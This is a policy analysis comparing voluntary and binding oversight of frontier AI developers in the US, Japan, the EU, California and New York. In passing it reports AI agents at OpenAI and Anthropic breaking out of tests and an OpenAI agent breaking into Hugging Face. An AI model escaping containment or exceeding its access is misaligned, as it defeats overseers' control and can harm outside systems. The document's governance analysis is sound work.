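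Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It has 120 days from adopting its charter, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks and jailbreaks.

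### Who the testers answer to

The administration, which prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre.

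In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. ABC News quotes critics who fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

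Both effects are possible. There is no public example of a changed finding, but one would be very hard to find now that CAISI no longer publishes its reports. When it did, outsiders could at least compare them with what a developer or another tester said about the same model.

The arrangement is also unwritten, so the Commerce Department and the White House can each refer Congress's questions about a missing report to the other. If the White House had taken over the centre by a published order, Congress would know whom to question.

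### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority the team has over a release |
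| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

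The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on December 31 and keep its promise without ever receiving a report. The board committee is to review compliance a month later, so it may well have no audit to consider. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies must monitor how their models behave in undefined "critical areas" and that missing a deadline carries no clear penalty.

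The auditor's independence is doubtful as well. The White House wants the auditor to "monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), but the company will choose the auditor and presumably pay the bill. Financial auditors work on the same terms, but they have accounting standards to apply and face penalties for signing off false accounts. AI auditors so far have no comparable standards or penalties.

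Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023. On 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor.

### What the government can give or withhold

The administration has more leverage over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. It has used part of that leverage for safety and part for other purposes, and has barely used the rest.

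The government's clearest use of contracts to put pressure on a developer was in a dispute over how the Defense Department could use AI models, not over safety testing. Early in 2026 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

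The government was using its buying power to get a developer to remove limits the developer regarded as safety measures. The department argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. That is a reasonable position on procurement, but it does not explain why the department went beyond ending the contract. The dispute also showed other developers that refusing the government can be expensive, which they may remember when CAISSI asks for a model.

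The June export letter had a stated security purpose, and the department withdrew it after Anthropic made security commitments. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, describing a "very careful, deliberate approach" meant to keep friendly countries from being attacked. Officials were most likely worried about hacking. But the letter went only to Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Defense Department and said that other models had the same minor weaknesses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. The department did not publish its reasons, which could have answered that suspicion.

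The government has leverage over developers because it holds classified information about foreign hackers that they want. Under the June order, agencies may share their benchmark results with developers, and a new clearinghouse pools information on software flaws from government and industry. The Congressional Research Service lists closer security cooperation among the benefits of taking part. Sharing this information rewards developers for participating and fits the purpose of testing well. There is no public sign that officials have withheld it to punish anyone, and they would be reluctant to, since an attack would mostly harm the developer's customers.

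A federal law is unlikely because Trump opposes one and Congress is deadlocked. In Segerson and Miceli's model, such a weak threat of legislation can support only an undemanding agreement. Trump has given up much of this leverage by saying publicly that he does not want to use it. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, a change some developers would welcome. An administration could offer to support a bill to do this in return for better testing, though there is no sign of such an offer so far.

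The administration's strongest tools have therefore been contracts and export rules, neither of which is aimed at the quality of a test. They give developers a stronger reason not to refuse a test, but they don't make anyone more likely to notice a token one. The fate of CAISSI's published reports suggests that token tests are now less likely to be noticed than before.

### What a developer could challenge in court

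The US Supreme Court considered informal pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that such conduct, if true, would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. An official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone's views. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

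The case resembles Lions Oil, in which the finance ministry stopped an importer by talking to its bank. Under *Vullo*, an American agency could not defend itself just by saying that it had only given advice. But Vullo escaped damages because an appeals court held in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

The ruling protects speech, and refusing a safety test is not obviously speech. Anthropic could argue in the Defense Department case that the government punished it for publicly expressed opinions. A developer that quietly declined to give CAISSI access to a model, and then lost a contract, would find that argument harder to make. Japan's Shinagawa ruling is broader because it protected a company that had simply refused, whatever its reasons.

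A developer can also argue that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority, and the June letter looks vulnerable to this argument. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the Department the power over remote access that it assumed it already had when it wrote the letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called this use of export law unprecedented. Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued. This customer had lost a service it was using, unlike the Iwate shopkeepers whom Japanese courts turned away. People who merely fear a badly tested model would still have trouble getting a court in either country to hear their case.

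### How far the Japanese comparison holds

| United States, 2026 | Japanese counterpart | Where they are alike | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coking coal | A ministry used trade controls against one company | The Commerce Department acted, while MITI never cut the coal below what the quota required |
| Official approval of GPT-5.6's first customers | MITI's demand for shopkeepers' consent before it accepted a new store | A request worked much like a permit | OpenAI waited about two weeks, while the chains often negotiated for seven or eight years |
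| Unpublished August framework | Article 36 of the Administrative Procedure Act | Officials make the same request of several companies | Japanese agencies must publish the common content, as a rule; Executive Order 14409 contains no such duty |
| September accord | Production cuts agreed by steelmakers and endorsed by MITI | The government lent its authority to promises that companies were willing to make | The steelmakers shared the gains from higher prices, while a thorough test brings a developer no such gain |
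| CAISSI staff reporting to the White House | A nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The testers answer to people who want the industry to succeed | The regulator's position was set out in law, while CAISSI's new one is informal |

According to Faisal, the task force has also begun to deal with the six companies through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Japanese ministries often worked through industry associations too, which let the industry decide much of what the ministries asked for. The accord already gives the companies some of this influence, since they will write their own minimum standards.

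Lutnick oversees both the centre that tests models by agreement and the office that issues export licences. A developer that refuses a test therefore has reason to worry about its next licence, much as Japanese firms worried about licences from MITI. But a developer that agrees also has reason to worry, because if CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a model with its safeguards off, the Commerce Department could forbid foreigners to use the model. This leverage may make developers more willing to accept testing but less candid during it.

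The comparison is weakest in the officials involved. Japanese ministries had large permanent staffs who knew their industries and would deal with the same firms for decades, so a company could predict fairly well how they would reward cooperation. CAISI lost two directors within months, and the rules for releasing a model changed several times in one summer. Developers don't know who will be in charge next year, so it is hard for them to judge how officials will reward an honest test.

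### The argument over keeping it voluntary

The administration's main argument for voluntary testing is speed. In the June order, it promises not to "stifle" innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump dropped the stricter draft for fear of losing ground to other countries. CAISI's agreements are flexible so that testers can respond to new abilities as they appear. The request to OpenAI supports this argument, because officials got a restricted launch within days. But the binding letter to Anthropic took effect just as quickly. An agency that already has statutory authority can issue an order as quickly as a request, so requests save time mainly when the alternative is to wait for a new law.

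Secrecy is a better reason for the classified benchmark than for the voluntary framework. If the test questions were published, attackers could learn hacking methods from them and developers could train their models on those questions. But the test date, model version and overall result reveal little, and UK AISI published roughly these details, and more, about GPT-6.2 Astra. Secrecy also doesn't require testing to be voluntary, since a law could mandate a classified test.

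Trump gave a third reason after signing the accord: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Getting into the models is hard, but CAISI had done it more than 40 times by May.

The companies mostly presented the accord as proof that they could be both fast and safe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, had reservations about making government previews a lasting requirement. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISSI, which would be unlikely if it wanted only weak oversight.

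Critics answer that competition makes such promises unreliable. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger. On the day of the accord, according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before one of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was under the same time pressure that led engineers at Daihatsu to cheat, and a promise to form another internal team would not relieve it.

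Just Security makes a different criticism, aimed more at the government than at the companies. An administration that rejects general safety rules must still act when a particular model alarms it, and may then have only private, one-off directives to use. Anthropic's experience in June closely fits this pattern. The company launched a model under a policy that required no licence, and within the week it lost the right to offer the model to foreigners, for reasons the government did not publish. A binding rule with a known threshold would have been formally stricter, but developers could have prepared for it, and their rivals would have had to meet it too.

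## Japan's AI guidance and the binding laws of the EU and US states

Japan began regulating AI by letting officials advise companies but not compel them, much as its ministries had once handled steelmakers and oil companies. Parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. Eighteen months later, the government is preparing to add penalties, partly because some companies would not cooperate. The European Union and California already have laws that impose duties on developers, but neither law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release.

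### What Japan's law lets officials do

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, mainly aims to get more people and companies to use AI. Most of the government's power over companies is in Article 16. It lets the state gather information about how companies develop and use AI, and analyse cases where improper use has violated people's rights. Officials can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

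Ministries could already give guidance on anything within their duties, so the Act added little power. It did clarify who was responsible by creating a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister.

On 19 December 2025 this headquarters published guidelines, which Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) summarises. They cover foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan. They ask developers to identify, assess and reduce the risk that people will misuse their models, and to be able to explain where their training data came from. But they set no mandatory standards and do not define "appropriate" development. The summary mentions no outside testing, so a developer could probably follow the guidelines without letting anyone outside the company test its model.

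Press reports had suggested that the government might publicly name companies that behaved badly, but the guidelines do not mention this. The law firm Clifford Chance still sees reasons to follow them: nobody knows how far "other necessary measures" could go, and directors who followed the guidelines would find it easier to defend themselves after an accident.

Japan's AI guidelines carry more force when the government makes compliance a condition of funding. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and farm data. When a farmer buys smart equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract has to comply with these guidelines, so suppliers who want subsidised customers have to comply too.

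### The requests over Sora 2 and Grok

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates videos from text, on 30 September 2025 and soon faced complaints of copyright infringement. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that Japan's Cabinet Office asked the company on 6 October to prevent such infringement. According to Heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, officials could also ask how Sora 2 worked and how OpenAI filtered and deleted videos, but could not punish the company for refusing. OpenAI had not publicly replied when Heise published its report.

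The request came within a week of the launch, so informal guidance was fast. But the request can't have prompted the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give rights holders more control over their characters. He made that promise in a blog post on 4 October, two days before the request, according to Ground News' *Japanese Government Makes Formal Request For OpenAI To Stop Copyright Infringement*.

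In January 2026, people around the world were using Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve the service immediately. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said X had not responded and the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama reported that guidance under the AI law might follow, so the first request was even softer than the guidance the law provides for.

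By then xAI had changed Grok. The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that late on 14 January the company said it had stopped users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI had apparently made the change without answering the Japanese government.

Regulators with binding powers were pressing the company at the same time. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, two days before the change (Ofcom, 2026). After the change, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January (Digital Policy Alert, *California Attorney General issued cease and desist letter to xAI*). The European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's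 DSA compliance*).

The British investigation is a more likely cause of the change than the Japanese request, although public anger may have mattered more than either. After the fix, the law also let Ofcom keep investigating what had gone wrong. But Ofcom admitted in February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits when it comes to chatbots.

Japanese officials obtained more from X when they had a binding law to enforce. Large platforms in Japan must publicly report each year on how they handle harmful posts. In June 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications demanded reports from some of them, and the answers showed that five companies, including Google, Meta and X, had left out required information. The ministry's *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) gave X and Google until 31 August to file an improvement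 plan in Japanese. They must then report on their progress every three months until April 2027. This is more than the Cabinet Office obtained in January, but it concerns paperwork, and the companies had already broken a binding duty.

### What Anthropic agreed to over Mythos

Japan had more success with Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed American officials in April 2026. On 15 May, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, who led the ruling party's work on cybersecurity. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* reports Taira as saying afterwards that Anthropic hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks. This was a statement of goodwill to a party official, and the only account of it came from Taira himself.

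Soon afterwards, on 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

Japan's request was probably only part of the reason for the access to Mythos. Three days before Sellitto met Taira, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had probably already told Japan's three largest banks that access was coming, according to the Nikkei newspaper, cited in Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). American officials could also take access away, as the June export order on Mythos 5 showed.

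The Japanese organisations were also getting a tool to find vulnerabilities in their own systems, not to test whether the model was safe to release. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models, has a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, signed when the company opened its Tokyo office. But none of the three best-known Japanese requests, over Sora 2, Grok and Mythos, is known to have led to a safety test.

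### Whether foreign developers "obey"

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from places with no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. It looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Japan had general AI rules in all four areas but no binding law in any.

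Japan's AI guidance looks weak on paper, but an anonymous Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited ministry guidance on screening telecoms suppliers on national-security grounds, which named no supplier, yet everyone understood which one the ministry meant.

This is one person's view, and the study did not check how companies behave. The view is plausible for a Japanese telecoms company, which will need the ministry's goodwill for decades. OpenAI and X do not need the Cabinet Office's permission to release a model, and X did not reply to it. The government's own working group also reported in November 2026 that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group did not name the companies, so they may have been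 Japanese, foreign or both, but their refusal shows that guidance on AI does not always mean "obey".

Foreign developers that want to sell to the Japanese state have something to lose. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) reports that 180,000 government employees are using the government's own AI service. The plan also aims to avoid depending too much on any one company, which would make it easier to drop a supplier. Schwab and colleagues describe procurement guidelines that require testing before a system goes into use and a new check after any major update to the model. A developer that earns little from the Japanese government can ignore these guidelines.

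"Obey" is therefore probably accurate for Japanese companies and for foreign ones that want government business. For other companies, the Cabinet Office is only making a request. Anthropic seems to be one of the foreign companies that want government business, since it opened an office in Tokyo and told Taira that Japan was one of its most important countries.

### Why Japan now wants penalties

The working group on revising the law first met on 28 October 2026. According to minutes cited by 日本時事新聞, members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others. They also found a gap in Article 16, which assumes that someone's rights have already been violated, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another gap was that no law covered the stage when a company develops and experiments with a model, which is when a safety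 test would be most useful.

The outline that followed in November would require providers of highly capable AI to guard against its misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. They would also have to report serious harm and answer the government's questions. The requirements would apply to foreign services with enough users in Japan.

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November, which the government wants to finish soon and submit to parliament. 日本時事新聞 explains that the penalties would be "indirect", falling on companies that ignore a demand for information or an order. The outline does not propose to punish a developer for building an unsafe model or skipping a test. Officials would still begin by asking, but they could act if a company refused. *Japan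 Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports planned fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections, and up to a year in prison for individuals.

A fine of that size would do little to deter a frontier developer, though a prison term might worry its managers in Tokyo. Inspections matter more in principle, because a developer that ran only a token test would risk being caught. But an inspector who visits a foreign developer's Tokyo office is unlikely to find the model or the test records there. Giving Japan's AI Safety Institute the right to test models would be more effective. The outline would expand the institute's role, but it does not specify whether developers would have to hand models over.

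The companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It already publishes risk reports about that often, so such a rule would add little to its work while binding its rivals. Google warned against rigid rules and asked Japan not to impose any duties before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that only local companies would have to comply if the law could not be enforced against foreign ones.

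Japan still issues guidance. Shortly before the working group met, the government adopted another voluntary code, which urges AI companies to disclose their training data. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reported that the Japanese public was sceptical because the code was not binding.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only six were in binding law. They count South Korea's AI law as the only law besides the EU's with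 an evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model, but elsewhere they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

The developer can do this testing itself, because the Act does not require a third party. A separate code of practice is more detailed, covering uplift studies and calling for independent evaluators in some cases, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The official technical standards that would give companies a firmer way to prove compliance do not exist yet.

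Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $30 billion, that is up to $900 million, more than a thousand times the fine reported for Japan. However, these powers cover models already on the market. The Act gives the Commission no general right to test a model before launch, which the American and British testers do by agreement.

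The Commission's first major cases may concern the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, EU law applies least during the period when a dangerous ability first appears. The argument is weaker when the model is already on the market, because a new test does not withdraw it. A wide exemption would also be hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires developers to test their models, because the Commission could not ask whether those tests were safe.

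Anton Leicht, a critic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no outside law can bind an American government that regards AI as a strategic asset. Fining an American company several hundred million dollars would test that view.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

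New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires outside testing of developers' models.

| | Must the developer test? | Must outsiders test before release? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, current law | No | No | None |
| Japan, planned amendment | It must take safety measures, with the details undecided | Not in the outline | 100 million yen, as reported |
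| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in the way its own framework describes | No | $1 million |

SB 53 addresses one weakness of the voluntary frameworks by making a company's promises enforceable. A developer that breaks a clear rule in its published framework now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. But the company still writes the rule, and the law may encourage it to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. That would be consistent with how thin Anthropic's California framework is.

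Regulators may also miss early warnings under the binding laws. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report near misses. An agent's failed attempt to break out of a test might therefore never appear in an official report.

### Whether binding law has produced better tests

There is little sign so far that binding law has led developers to do more safety testing. The government tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR's study of Anthropic, were all done by agreement with the developers. The EU Act had existed for two years before the Commission could fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models, and four months of enforcement is too short to judge their effect. Some developers may have tested more to comply, but they were already testing for their own reasons, so the law's effect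 is hard to isolate.

Voluntary testing has also given testers more access than any of these laws require, including access to unreleased models and models without safeguards. Developers probably allowed this partly because the testers had no power to punish them. A developer that expects a large fine if testers find a problem will want its lawyers involved and may offer only the access the law requires. This is the best argument for keeping testing voluntary, and it applies most strongly to a small number of developers who want to know what is wrong with their models.

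The weakness of informal guidance is that developers choose whether to take part and on what terms, including how long testers get and what they may publish. Some companies declined to take part when the Japanese government tried to investigate. Of these tools, only a law can compel a developer that does not want to cooperate and has nothing to gain from it.

Britain and the EU each have half of what a good system needs. UK AISI has skilled testers and a record of serious findings, but it cannot make a developer change anything. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the study by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU's can act on its findings. But the EU is still building its capacity to test, and the Commission has promised to fund more of it by 2027.

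Making a testing requirement legally binding also does not determine what the test should contain. Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions in the study allow or require companies to assess themselves, and most of those that call for safety testing do not define failure, so they can lead to many tests that no model could fail.

Japan may soon provide a better comparison than any available now. If parliament passes the bill, the same officials will question many of the same companies under a law that can penalize them for not answering. The government could then publish how many of the companies that ignored Article 16 start to answer, and whether any let the AI Safety Institute test a model it had not seen before.
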